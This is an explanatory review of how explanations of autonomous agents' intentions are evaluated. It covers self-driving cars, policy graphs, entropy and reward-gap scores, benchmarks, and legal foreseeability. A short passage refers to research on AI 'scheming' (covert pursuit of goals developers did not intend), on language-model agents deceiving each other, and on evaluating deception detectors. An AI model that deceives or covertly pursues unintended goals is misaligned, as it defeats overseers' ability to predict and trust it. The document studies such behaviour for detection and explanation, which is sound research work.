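# Measuring the reliability of explanations of autonomous agents: intention, foreseeability and user satisfaction

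## What an explanation of an agent's intentions claims

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action without a person making each choice. Examples include self-driving cars, game-playing programs, and language-model assistants that browse the web or write software. People usually explain what such a system did by stating what it was trying to do. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable, have proposed many ways to measure the quality of these explanations, but they do not all measure the same thing. The explanations also matter to courts, because when an agent injures someone, a judge applying negligence law has to ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated the risk.

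Suppose a self-driving car brakes at a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. A passenger asks why, and an engineer answers that it braked "to let the pedestrian cross". An agent's state is a description of its situation at one moment. When the car braked, its state might have included its speed, its place in the lane, the crossing ahead and the waiting pedestrian. The car's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but often a neural network learns it from data, and then nobody can tell from the network's numbers why this state led to braking. In reinforcement learning, one common way of learning a policy, developers define a reward, a score that might, for example, rise when the car makes progress and fall when it hits something. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as it can.

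The engineer's answer uses a different vocabulary, the one people use to describe each other. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, such as that someone is waiting at the kerb. A desire is a state of affairs the agent favours, and it can have several that conflict, such as keeping up its speed and letting the person cross. An intention is narrower than a desire. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined it as a goal that the agent has chosen and committed to, and that continues to guide its actions.

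A telic explanation (many papers write "teleological") gives the purpose of an action. The alternative is to list the inputs that mattered, for example that the pedestrian detector's output and the crossing markings contributed most to a vehicle's braking command. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, trace the difference to two meanings of "why", "what caused" and "what for". A cook asked why they put a pot on the hob could truthfully answer that the pot was full of water and the hob was free, but most cooks would say that they are making pasta.

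In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) apply the distinction to driving, including the braking case. They define the desire to let a pedestrian cross as a set of states, in which the car is moving with a crossing and at least one pedestrian in front of it, together with the actions of braking or stopping. This desire is the observer's hypothesis, which the researchers check on a policy graph, a statistical summary of the car's recorded behaviour, without examining the car's software.

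### The case for explaining by intention

In *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (2024), Victor Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue for telic explanations. Actions mostly come in sequences, and one intention can sum up a long sequence in a few words. Listeners can then ask for more detail. In the paper's example, an agent moved up because it wanted a sponge. If the listener asks for more, the next answer is that the agent believed the sponges were up there, and the one after that is that it saw one in the upper part of its visual field. Knowing the intention also helps other people anticipate the rest of a manoeuvre and compare the agent's aims with their own values, for instance when a car barely slows in a busy area and seems to put speed before safety.

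The same paper concedes that AI systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, because they lack consciousness and subjective experience. Taken literally, that would make every telic explanation of a car false. The usual reply draws on a distinction made by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a study of attitudes to robots, summarises it. People rely on intuitive physics, the "physical stance", to predict a falling object. They do better with the "intentional stance", which treats mental states as the source of behaviour, when predicting things that behave in more complex ways. On this reading, the engineer's answer describes a pattern in what the car does and makes no claim about its inner life.

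Saying that an agent intended something still implies how it would act in other circumstances. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, point out that goals are causes that persist when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. Likewise, a car that aims to let pedestrians cross should do so in many different situations, unlike one that merely happened to brake. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, similarly treats intention as the state of the world that an agent plans toward. Because agents trained by reinforcement learning contain no explicit model of their beliefs, the thesis assigns a degree of confidence to an intention instead of a yes or no.

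### Four questions about one explanation

A passenger who hears that the car braked to let the pedestrian cross might want to know any of these:

- Does the explanation match what produced the car's decision? This is fidelity; people who work on language models say "faithfulness".
- Does the car have the aim that the engineer named?
- Can a person who has heard the explanation say in advance what the car will do? This is predictability.
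- Does the person like the explanation? This is satisfaction, which researchers usually measure by asking for ratings on a five-point scale.

Suppose the network has learned to brake for the painted stripes, whether or not anyone is standing there. The engineer's answer is wrong about both the cause of the braking and its aim. A passenger who believes it will still predict the car correctly at every crossing where somebody is waiting, but will wrongly expect it not to brake at an empty one. If the passenger never meets an empty crossing, none of their predictions will reveal the error.

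An explanation can also be faithful without identifying the agent's aim. For example, it may be true that the pedestrian detector's output contributed most to a car's braking command. But this is consistent with both a car that gives way to people and a car whose training only penalised collisions, which might edge round the pedestrian as soon as a gap opened.

An explanation can also mislead when it states the agent's aim correctly. For example, a car might give way to everyone its cameras detect, but the cameras might miss people in dark clothes at night. A passenger who knows only that the car aims to give way to people will expect it to stop for them. To predict what an agent will do from its goals, a person also needs to know what the agent believes, so explanations need a vocabulary that includes belief.

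A complete printout of the network has perfect fidelity but is useless to the passenger. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a general conflict between reliability, which depends only on the sender of an explanation, and interpretability, which depends on the receiver. The most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the most interpretable one might be a misleading simplification.

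Satisfaction is the easiest of the four to measure and the least informative about the car. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain what a blue car did in short animated driving scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. In one scene the car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. Raters gave 4.8 out of 5 to the explanation that it acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians", and 2.06 to "It just followed the directions." A causal explanation, which cited the waiting pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn as influences, also scored 4.78. But across all 14 scenes, the best predictor of a high rating was how much raters thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions. The raters saw only the animation, and nobody checked the explanations they preferred against a driving program. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write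 in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that self-reported ratings measure users' opinions and cannot show whether an explanation works for its purpose.

### Two senses of foreseeability

The word "foreseeable" causes trouble between engineers and lawyers because it is ambiguous. An engineer may mean "predictable", in the sense that a person can tell what the agent will do next. In law, the word concerns a risk of harm and somebody who might have prevented it. *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess et al., 2025) summarises the rule that a court generally cannot find a person or company negligent unless they actually foresaw the risk, or a reasonable person in a similar situation would have. This rule keeps liability within reasonable limits.

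Kraus and colleagues give the example of a child who runs after a ball into a quiet residential street and is killed by a self-driving car that continues forward. The car had not predicted the child, and the manufacturer had probably never simulated such an event. Manufacturers currently judge foreseeability by bounds derived from simulations, and by that method the death was unforeseeable. Kraus and colleagues reject this result because any driver should expect a child to follow a ball on a street like that. They would replace the bounds with a calculation that weighs the burden of precautions against the probable harm.

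Conversely, a car may stop just as dependably at every crossing and still be part of an accident that no reasonable person would have anticipated, such as scaffolding collapsing onto a pedestrian the car has stopped for.

Defendants have an incentive to conflate the two senses. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a study of US negligence law, Abungu (2026) warns that developers may call a harm unforeseeable because its causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure. Abungu argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility. That seems right at least for the simplest version of the defence, because a developer who knows that an agent behaves unpredictably already knows something about the risk.

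Accountability requires foreseeability in both the predictive and the legal sense. Before an accident, a pedestrian can step out safely, and a supervisor can intervene in time, only if they can predict what the car will do. Afterwards, a court has to decide whether someone should have foreseen and prevented the harm. Montese and colleagues argue that existing explanation methods are insufficient to ensure accountability because they lack objective measures of foreseeability, and they cite Kraus and colleagues in support. The passage they cite concerns the legal sense. Given a list of influential inputs, or a statement of what would have changed the decision, people must still work out for themselves who was most responsible and how to divide the liability, a process that Kraus and colleagues call "extremely subjective". Montese and colleagues respond by measuring how often an observer can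 attribute an intention to the car and how often the car then fulfils it, which are both measures of predictability. These could be useful evidence of what a manufacturer ought to have anticipated, but they do not settle the legal question, which depends on what a reasonable actor would have foreseen and not only on the car's record.

### Why opaque agents make this hard

An agent is opaque when outsiders cannot access its policy, or when the policy is too complex for anyone to understand. Observers then have only its behaviour as evidence, and people readily see purposes in behaviour.

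For the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduates and asked them only to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described the actions of living beings, usually people, and 19 of them told a connected story, typically of two men and a woman. Of another 44 people who watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, although their stories varied much more. Their questionnaire asked what kind of person each shape was, which weakens this result as evidence. Heider and Simmel said explicitly that they were not studying whether the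 interpretations were correct, and the cardboard shapes had no intentions to interpret correctly. Later researchers got similar effects with much shorter films. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this work, describes animations of 13 to 23 seconds that convey a range of social plots.

People do the same with cars. When Gyevnar and colleagues asked participants simply to describe the blue car's actions, 138 of 361 answers (38%) contained purposive phrases. The researchers counted these by keyword, and the most frequent was "wait to", so the count is weak evidence that participants had a theory about the car's aims. For a firmer test, they told half of the people writing explanations that the car drove itself and let the other half assume a human driver. They found no difference in how much purpose raters saw in the explanations or how good raters thought they were. Other experiments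 do find a difference. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a review, reports a brain-imaging study in which only human partners activated the regions involved in reasoning about other minds, and another study in which participants attributed intentions to humans significantly more often than to machines. Some talk of a machine's goals is probably just shorthand, as when a driver complains that the car doesn't want to start.

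Specialists also describe models in terms of beliefs and preferences that their findings do not support, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which criticises research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of language-model agents that sometimes deceive each other, defends such vocabulary on the ground that an observer who infers a goal from the first half of an agent's run can predict the second half far better. It also acknowledges that establishing whether an agent did something intentionally is often difficult, even with the agent's written reasoning available. Attributing a goal to an agent can therefore help predict its behaviour without establishing what the agent intended.

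Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that inferring an agent's purposes from a handful of observations risks self-deception, and recommend testing each supposed desire over many interactions. Such tests are difficult because researchers usually have no record of the agent's aims to test against. They can check a program that recognises animals in photographs against labels people have already attached, but they have no such label for the aim behind a braking manoeuvre. Programmers can partly avoid this problem by building an agent on an explicit belief-desire-intention architecture, which lets them read its goals directly. Researchers can also train several agents on different rewards, so that they know what each one learned to pursue overall. But a reward for reaching the destination safely does not settle why the car braked at a particular crossing, and Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective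 method for determining an agent's "true" sub-goal. They suggest that researchers may have to annotate sub-goals by hand, in which case explanations would be checked against human interpretation rather than independent evidence.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, face the same problem with language models. They argue that labelling a model's output as deliberate deception requires claims about its internal beliefs and goals, which are difficult to make at best, and that for current models there may be no definite answer. They see some use in placing a model in closely related situations and watching what changes. Researchers could easily do the same with the car by showing it an empty crossing, or a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb with no wish to cross.

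## Checking an explanation against the agent's recorded decisions

If an explanation correctly describes how an agent chooses its actions, a program that follows the explanation should choose the same actions. In the simplest objective test of fidelity, researchers build a readable model of the agent, let it act in the agent's place, and measure how far the two differ. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write this difference as D(π_RL, π_XRL), where π_RL is the opaque policy, π_XRL is the readable one, and D is a measure of distance. They also report that the field has no agreed way to measure explainability. The choice of D can therefore change the result, since two policies can be close by one measure and far apart by another.

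The readable model can be a decision tree, a short program or a set of rules. It can also be a policy graph, which researchers can build from recordings alone.

### Building a policy graph

The researcher first records the situation at each step, the agent's action and the situation that followed. The researcher then describes every situation using a fixed list of true-or-false statements, called predicates. For a car, these might be "the car is moving", "there is a crossing ahead" and "a pedestrian is at the kerb". Situations in which the same predicates are true count as one state, and each state becomes a node of the graph.

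The rest is counting. Suppose the recordings contain 200 moments at which all three statements are true. The car braked in 180 of them, and in 170 of those 180 it had stopped by the next step. The estimated probability of braking in this state, P(a|s), is 180/200 = 0.9. The probability that braking leads to a stop, P(s′|s,a), is 170/180, or about 0.94. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, gives the number on each edge of the graph as the product of the two:

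P(s′,a|s) = P(a|s) · P(s′|s,a)

In this example, that is 0.85, or 170 of the 200 moments. The first factor describes the agent's choices, and the second describes how the world responds. The graph can also be used to simulate the agent. The simulation looks up the current state and picks an action at random, with each action as likely as it was in the agent's recorded decisions. In this state, it would brake nine times out of ten.

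Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) state in *Policy Graphs and Intention* that these calculations assume the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. This assumption would fail for a car that drives on after a pedestrian has waved it through, unless one of the predicates recorded the wave.

A person has to choose the predicates. If there are too few, situations that the agent treats differently end up in the same node, but if there are too many, each state occurs so rarely that its frequencies are unreliable, and the graph becomes too large to read. Software can choose the dividing lines instead, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the results may need explaining too, such as a split between "high" and "low" sugar at an arbitrary threshold.

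### Entropy and the reward gap

One way to score a graph is by how much uncertainty it leaves. Entropy measures this in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate one entropy for the agent's action and another for the outcome:

H_a(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) log₂ P(a|s)

H_w(s) = −Σ_a P(a|s) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) log₂ P(s′|s,a)

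For the car at the crossing, the action entropy H_a is 0.47 bits. Assuming that driving on always leads to the same next state, the outcome entropy H_w is 0.28 bits. Their sum is the state's total entropy. To score a whole graph, the researchers average over its states, weighting each by the share of time the agent spends in it.

The other score is the reward gap. It requires access to the agent's environment, because somebody has to run the stand-in there and compare its total reward with the agent's:

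ΔR(T) = E[Σ R(sₜ, π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁)] − E[Σ R(sₜ, π_PG(sₜ), sₜ₊₁)]

R is the reward for one step, π is the agent's policy, π_PG is the stand-in's policy, and both sums run over an episode of T steps. The predicates needed to explain the agent's actions should also be the ones needed to act well, so a large loss of reward suggests that the graph is missing something important.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried both scores on Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents earn points together by delivering onion soup. They built their graphs from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. One agent they studied, the "human-collaborating agent", was trained by reinforcement learning to work with a program that imitates human players. The basic description of a state covers what the agent is holding, the condition of each pot, and the next move towards each useful object. Richer descriptions add what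 the partner is holding, the partner's direction, or both. The table gives the results for two kitchens. Simple is a cramped room with one pot. In Random 0, a counter separates the agents, and the partner has to pass onions and dishes across it.

| Description of the state | Simple: H_a | Simple: H_w | Simple: reward change | Random 0: H_a | Random 0: H_w | Random 0: reward change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
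| Basic | 1.46 | 0.52 | −60.96 | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| With partner's object | 1.41 | 0.74 | −34.66 | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
| With partner's direction | 1.38 | 0.72 | −25.26 | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.61 |
| With both | 1.31 | 0.90 | −7.36 | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.61 |

The reward changes are given here with the signs that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues print, which are the reverse of those their formula produces. The pair in Random 0 averaged 107.99 points with the real agent, so an entry of −107.99 must mean that the stand-in scored nothing, which the formula would record as +107.99.

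In Simple, the richer descriptions cut the action entropy from 1.46 to 1.31 bits and the stand-in's loss of reward from 61 points to 7, or from about a quarter of the team score of 251 to 3%. The stand-in still does not predict individual actions well. Choosing at random among Overcooked's six actions would give 2.58 bits, and the best description removes only about half of that. Total entropy rises from 1.98 to 2.21 bits, because a graph that includes the partner also has to predict the partner's movements. Choosing the description with the lowest total entropy would therefore select the worst stand-in.

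Action entropy can also be misleading. In Random 0, adding the partner's object gives a lower action entropy than adding the partner's direction (1.57 against 1.65 bits), yet the stand-in with the object scores zero and the one with the direction scores as well as the agent. With both additions, the stand-in outscores the agent by almost nine points. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat such a result as a reason for doubt, because a stand-in that does better than the agent has captured a different policy.

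The reward gap can also mislead in a team game, because a partner can make up for a poor stand-in. In a third kitchen, the human-collaborating agent had failed to train properly and its partner did all the work. The stand-ins lost only 11 to 14 of the pair's 102 points, but replacing that agent with almost anything would have lowered the score only slightly.

### The traffic-light example

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues devised a small example to show why entropy can favour the wrong description. An agent faces a traffic light and can go up, left, down or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red brings a penalty, and all other moves have neither. The agent's choice does not affect the next light, which is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%. The agent follows an optimal policy. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks left, down or right with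 equal probability.

Suppose a policy graph can use only one predicate. The predicate "the light is green" puts yellow and red in the same state. A stand-in that uses it always goes up on green and never on red, so it is optimal too. "The light is red" puts yellow and green in the same state. Green makes up one eleventh of that state, so a stand-in that uses this predicate goes up on green only one time in eleven and loses about 91% of the agent's reward.

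The second description nevertheless has the better (lower) action entropy. With the green predicate, the combined yellow-and-red state has an entropy of 1.22 bits and occurs 95% of the time, which gives an average of 1.15 bits. With the red predicate, the average is 0.45 × 1.58 + 0.55 × 0.44, or about 0.95 bits. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues report 0.89 and 0.71, which do not follow from the probabilities they state (0.71 is the red light's contribution alone), but the ordering is the same. Harmless variation on red and yellow, which are common, affects the entropy score far more than a serious mistake on green, which is rare.

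Some researchers average over states without weighting them by frequency. That would give the right answer here, 0.61 bits for the green predicate against 1.01 for the red, but it counts a state the agent visited once as much as one it visited a thousand times. Looking only at "critical" states, identified by their low action entropy, would miss the red light, where the agent's choice looks random even though it must avoid one of the four actions.

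The reward gap ranks the two descriptions correctly, but the perfect score it gives the green predicate is slightly too high. The agent and the stand-in earn the same reward even though they behave differently on yellow, where the agent always goes left and the stand-in does so only 68% of the time.

Counting matching actions would catch that difference. *xSRL* (2024), which explains agents with a graph and pays special attention to safety, includes such a score. The best result was 63.4%, for an agent operating undisturbed, and it fell to 42.8% when an adversary interfered. The paper presents the first figure as evidence that the graph captures the agent's behaviour effectively. That seems generous, since the graph gets more than a third of the actions wrong. The fall under attack is more worrying in practice, because people are especially likely to want an explanation when something has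 gone wrong.

### Scores for other kinds of explanation

Many explanations list only the inputs or moments that mattered most. They do not describe a whole policy, so they cannot be run in the agent's place. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual test, in which researchers remove the states or inputs listed as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. A bigger drop counts as higher fidelity.

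Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, turned this idea into a benchmark with four fidelity scores:

- AIM replaces the inputs ranked as important with a neutral value, usually zero, and measures how often the agent's choice stays the same. Lower is better.
- AUM does the same to the unimportant inputs. Higher is better.
- PGI adds a little random noise to the k most important inputs and measures the average change in the model's output, E[|f(x) − f(x′)|]. Higher is better.
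- PGU adds noise to the k least important inputs. Lower is better.

They compared seven explanation methods on four games with numerical inputs, and the scores often disagreed. On Lunar Lander, their own method, TabularSHAP, came first on AIM and AUM, while TabularLIME came first on PGI and PGU but fifth on AIM and AUM. On Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, TabularSHAP again had the best AIM and AUM. But noise in the inputs it ranked as unimportant changed the output more than noise in the inputs it ranked as important (0.522 against 0.452), so its ranking was backwards by that test.

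Xiong and colleagues blame the noise-based scores, which they say lack a solid theoretical framework. But replacing inputs with zero also has problems. In Cart Pole, a pole angle of zero means that the pole is upright, not that the angle is missing, so the agent will act on it. Xiong and colleagues also scored each method under two definitions of "important" and kept the better result, which favors methods that do well under only one definition.

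The benchmark's fifth score, relative input stability, measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. It divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input and takes the largest result over nearby inputs, so lower is better. On Cart Pole the scores ranged from 13.7 to 54.7. Stability is useful to people who rely on an explanation, but it is not evidence that the explanation is true, because a method that gave the same list of inputs for every decision would get a perfect score.

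Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four measures meant to apply to any kind of explanation. D is the difference in performance between the opaque model and a transparent one. If an opaque cancer detector is 99.5% accurate and the best transparent model is 95.5% accurate, D is 0.04. R penalises the number of rules in the explanation. With a penalty of 0.005 for each rule after the first, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02. F applies the same kind of penalty to the number of input features, perhaps only beyond the first seven or so. S penalises instability, measured by resampling the data and comparing how similar the resulting explanations are.

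Only D, the difference in performance between the agent's model and the transparent one, bears on whether the explanation is true, and it does so indirectly. Two models can perform equally well without being equivalent. For example, two detectors that are each 99% accurate can disagree on up to 2% of scans if they make different mistakes. Rosenfeld treats the models as equivalent when D is zero and recommends using the transparent one, which is reasonable even if they are not equivalent. In Rosenfeld's own example, the radiologists are less accurate than the machine but find the cancers it misses.

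Such measures are still needed because, as Rosenfeld argued, users who perform better with an explanation may not have understood the agent if the explanation follows a different logic from the agent's. In *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) ask assessors to rate the reliability of a system's explanations as low or high and to record what makes them reliable. When the explanations come from a separate model, they recommend changing the supposed reasons in hypothetical scenarios and checking that the behaviour changes too.

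### Newer benchmarks

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that relatively few of the surveyed papers compared their explanation method with others. Gyevnar and Towers identify the lack of standard benchmarks as an obstacle even for researchers who use objective measures. One benchmark, XRL-Bench, covers only methods that rank inputs, not policy graphs or statements of purpose.

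*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, a benchmark for a problem that these scores mostly do not address. A language model asked why a game-playing agent collected wood can give a sensible answer from general knowledge of such games, without any information about that agent. The benchmark's questions about an open-world game are therefore designed so that general knowledge is not enough to answer them. This is an improvement on asking whether an explanation sounds right. A weakness is that the same language model, Qwen3-32B, both produced and graded the answers.

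Another check is whether an explanation helps somebody repair the agent. Xiong and colleagues describe a case from the online game *Naraka: Bladepoint*, in which a computer-controlled fighter kept repeating an ordinary attack when it should have moved on to a special one. TabularSHAP traced this to an input that marked the special attack as unavailable. Engineers then found a bug that made the game treat the fighter as off the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the fighter learned to combine the two attacks.

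Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, plan to turn such repairs into a benchmark called EvalXRL. A language-model coding agent will receive a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use as often as its budget allows. The score will be the repaired agent's reward. Other runs will provide no explanation method, so that the explanations do not get credit for repairs the coding agent could have made by reading the source code. Rachum and colleagues have published the design and hypotheses but no results.

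### Why matching actions do not establish aims

*Policy graphs in action*, an earlier demonstration of the method, argues that explanations drawn from the graph are valid if a stand-in resembles the original agent. That is fair for explanations of the form "in this situation it usually brakes", but not for explanations that name a purpose, because agents with different aims can take the same actions.

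Two of the faults that Rachum and colleagues plan to introduce illustrate this. Their Treasure Grid is a board of 36 squares with large treasures worth 10 points, small ones worth 1, and pits that cost 5. One faulty agent learns to discount the future too steeply, multiplying a reward by 0.3 for every extra step. To this agent, a large treasure two steps further away than a small one is worth only 0.9 points. Another agent learns on a board where large treasures are worth 1.5 points instead of 10. Both are supposed to settle for nearby small treasures. If their recorded moves were the same, their policy graphs would be too, and one stand-in would serve equally well for both. But "it has little interest in large treasures" would be true only of the second agent, because the first passes them up only when they take too long to reach.

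Regular behaviour is also a poor guide to what matters to an agent. The agent at the traffic light always goes left on yellow, which looks deliberate but earns it no reward. On red, its choices look random, although it is avoiding a penalty. A graph with a separate node for each colour would let a stand-in copy the policy exactly, but it would not show this because it contains the agent's actions and not its rewards.

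A policy graph can separate two possible aims only if the recordings include a situation where those aims would lead to different actions, such as the empty crossing in the example of the braking car. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that statistics of past behaviour are not enough to answer questions about what an agent would have done in other circumstances. They have people propose the aims, then calculate from the graph how likely the agent is to fulfil each one.

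## Calculating an intention and scoring its reliability

Checking a supposed aim against a policy graph first requires expressing it in terms of the graph's states and actions. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write a desire as a pair, d = ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is the set of states in which the agent could fulfil the desire and a_d is the action that would fulfil it. For a cleaning robot's desire to recharge, S_d might contain every state in which the battery is low and the charging port is within reach, and a_d would be docking. This format suits aims that consist of taking a certain action in a certain situation, but not aims that are never finished, such as keeping a pole upright, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues leave for later work.

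Suppose a delivery robot starts each episode in a corridor. It reaches the door at the end with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes to its charger, which ends the episode. At the door, it delivers its parcel with probability 0.9, which also ends the episode, and otherwise returns to the corridor. For the desire to deliver, S_d contains only the door, and a_d is handing over the parcel. If each visit to a place takes one step, the robot spends 50% of its time in the corridor, 40% at the door and 10% charging.

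A quick way to check the desire is to measure the share of time the agent spends in S_d, here 0.4, and how often it takes the action a_d when it is there, here 0.9. In the Overcooked kitchen where the human-collaborating agent had failed to train, this check alone showed that the agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the desires the researchers had proposed. But the two frequencies cannot explain why the delivery robot moves along the corridor, where it has nobody to deliver to yet, and most agents spend most of their time in states like that.

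### The intention value

The intention value I_d(s) extends the desire backwards to those earlier states. It is the probability that the agent will fulfil desire d if it starts from state s. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define it as a sum over all the paths p that lead from s to a state in S_d:

I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p)

P(p) = Π_t P(aₜ|sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The second line multiplies the graph's probabilities for every step along the path. From the corridor, the robot's shortest path is to go to the door and deliver, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It might also reach the door, turn back, return and then deliver, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0576. There are infinitely many such paths, but for a small graph one can get the total from two equations:

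I(corridor) = 0.8 · I(door)

I(door) = 0.9 + 0.1 · I(corridor)

The solution is 0.783 for the corridor and 0.978 for the door. The charging station has a value of zero because the episode ends there.

The calculation stops following a path once the agent has fulfilled the desire. Montese (2024), in *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, gives the example of a car that is certain to reach destination A and then destination B. Without this rule, the car would have a 200% probability of fulfilling its desire to drive to a destination. Montese's wording is slightly too strict because it excludes any path that passes through another state in S_d, whether or not the agent acted there. That would exclude the delivery robot's second attempts and give the corridor a value of 0.72. The published algorithm excludes only the steps in which the agent performs a_d.

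The algorithm works backwards from S_d, which for the robot means starting with a value of 0.9 for the door. The corridor leads to the door with probability 0.8, so the corridor gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The door leads back to the corridor when the robot fails to deliver, so the door gains 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, which brings it to 0.972. The next round adds 0.0576 to the corridor and 0.00576 to the door. The program discards any addition below a cut-off ε, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues usually set at 0.0001. Here it stops after a few rounds, with both results within 0.0001 of the exact values.

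### Answering "what", "how" and "why"

An agent may have some small chance of fulfilling almost any desire, and people tend to read too much into small probabilities. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore ask the observer to choose a commitment threshold C, between 0 and 1, and to attribute an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) ≥ C. A sceptical observer will choose a high threshold.

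**What do you intend to do in state s?** The answer lists every desire whose intention value is at least C. The robot in the corridor has an attributed intention to deliver when C = 0.5, but when C = 0.8 it has none until it reaches the door.

**How do you plan to fulfil d?** One algorithm repeatedly moves to the next state with the highest intention value until it reaches S_d. This gives the most favourable route, which for the robot is to go to the door and then deliver. Another algorithm samples routes at random, using the frequencies in the graph, and sorts them into successes and failures. A route fails when the intention value drops below C and succeeds as soon as it reaches S_d. The robot's arrival at the door therefore counts as a success, even though it will sometimes leave without delivering.

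**Why would you take action a in state s?** If the agent has no attributed intention in that state, there is no answer. Otherwise, the program calculates how much the action is expected to raise the value of each attributed intention:

Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

If going to the door always gets the robot there, it raises the value from 0.783 to 0.978, so "in order to deliver" is a good answer. Going to charge lowers the value to zero, so the desire to deliver cannot explain that action. Some actions, such as buying a lottery ticket, make sense even though they usually fail. For these, the program reports the probability that the action will help and by how much. If no desire benefits in this way, the program classes the action as unintentional, which only means that none of the listed desires accounts for it. The formula needs an exception for a_d itself, because delivering the parcel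 ends the episode and the program would otherwise count delivering as working against the desire to deliver.

These questions cover what the psychologist Bertram Malle calls reason explanations, which make up about three quarters of the explanations people give for intentional behaviour. They do not cover where a desire came from. They also cannot be answered for an action the agent never took during the recordings, because the graph has no frequencies for it.

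Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example from Simple, the cramped Overcooked kitchen. The human-collaborating agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. With C = 0.5, it intends to serve the soup, with an intention value of 0.505. It would use the dish on the pot because this raises the expected value by 0.08, to about 0.585. Its plan is to take the soup, go right, go down and serve it. This is a best-case route, along which the value climbs to 0.82, 0.89 and 1.0.

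The "what" answer in this example is also sensitive to the threshold. At 0.51, the agent would have no intention in this state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say the value is low because the agent's partner is near the dishes and may be about to serve the soup instead. In the graph, the agent gives up serving 49.5% of the time, which they interpret as letting the partner do it.

### The two scores

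The threshold C divides the graph's states into those with an attributed intention and those without. Let S(I_d) be the set of states where I_d(s) ≥ C, and let P(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define two scores.

The attributed intention probability is the share of time in which an observer can attribute the intention to the agent:

P(s ∈ S(I_d)) = Σ_{s∈S(I_d)} P(s)

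The expected intention probability is the average intention value over those same states, weighted by time:

E(I_d) = Σ_{s∈S(I_d)} I_d(s) · P(s) / P(s ∈ S(I_d))

They treat the first as a measure of how interpretable the agent's behaviour is, and the second as a measure of how reliable the explanations are. The robot's scores at two thresholds are:

| | C = 0.5 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| States with an attributed intention | corridor, door | door |
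| Attributed intention probability | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Expected intention probability | (0.5 × 0.783 + 0.4 × 0.978) / 0.9 = 0.87 | 0.98 |

Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves the robot's time in the corridor unexplained. An observer can plot both scores for every value of C and choose a balance between them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also use the area under the resulting curve to compare different ways of describing the agent's states.

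The score for a whole list of desires is the highest intention value in each state, I_Any(s) = max_d I_d(s), so it depends on how finely the observer divides the desires. Suppose an agent is carrying an onion and has a 0.45 probability of putting it in each of two pots. If the observer lists a separate desire for each pot, the agent has no attributed intention at C = 0.5. If the observer merges them into one desire to put the onion in a pot, the intention value is 0.9.

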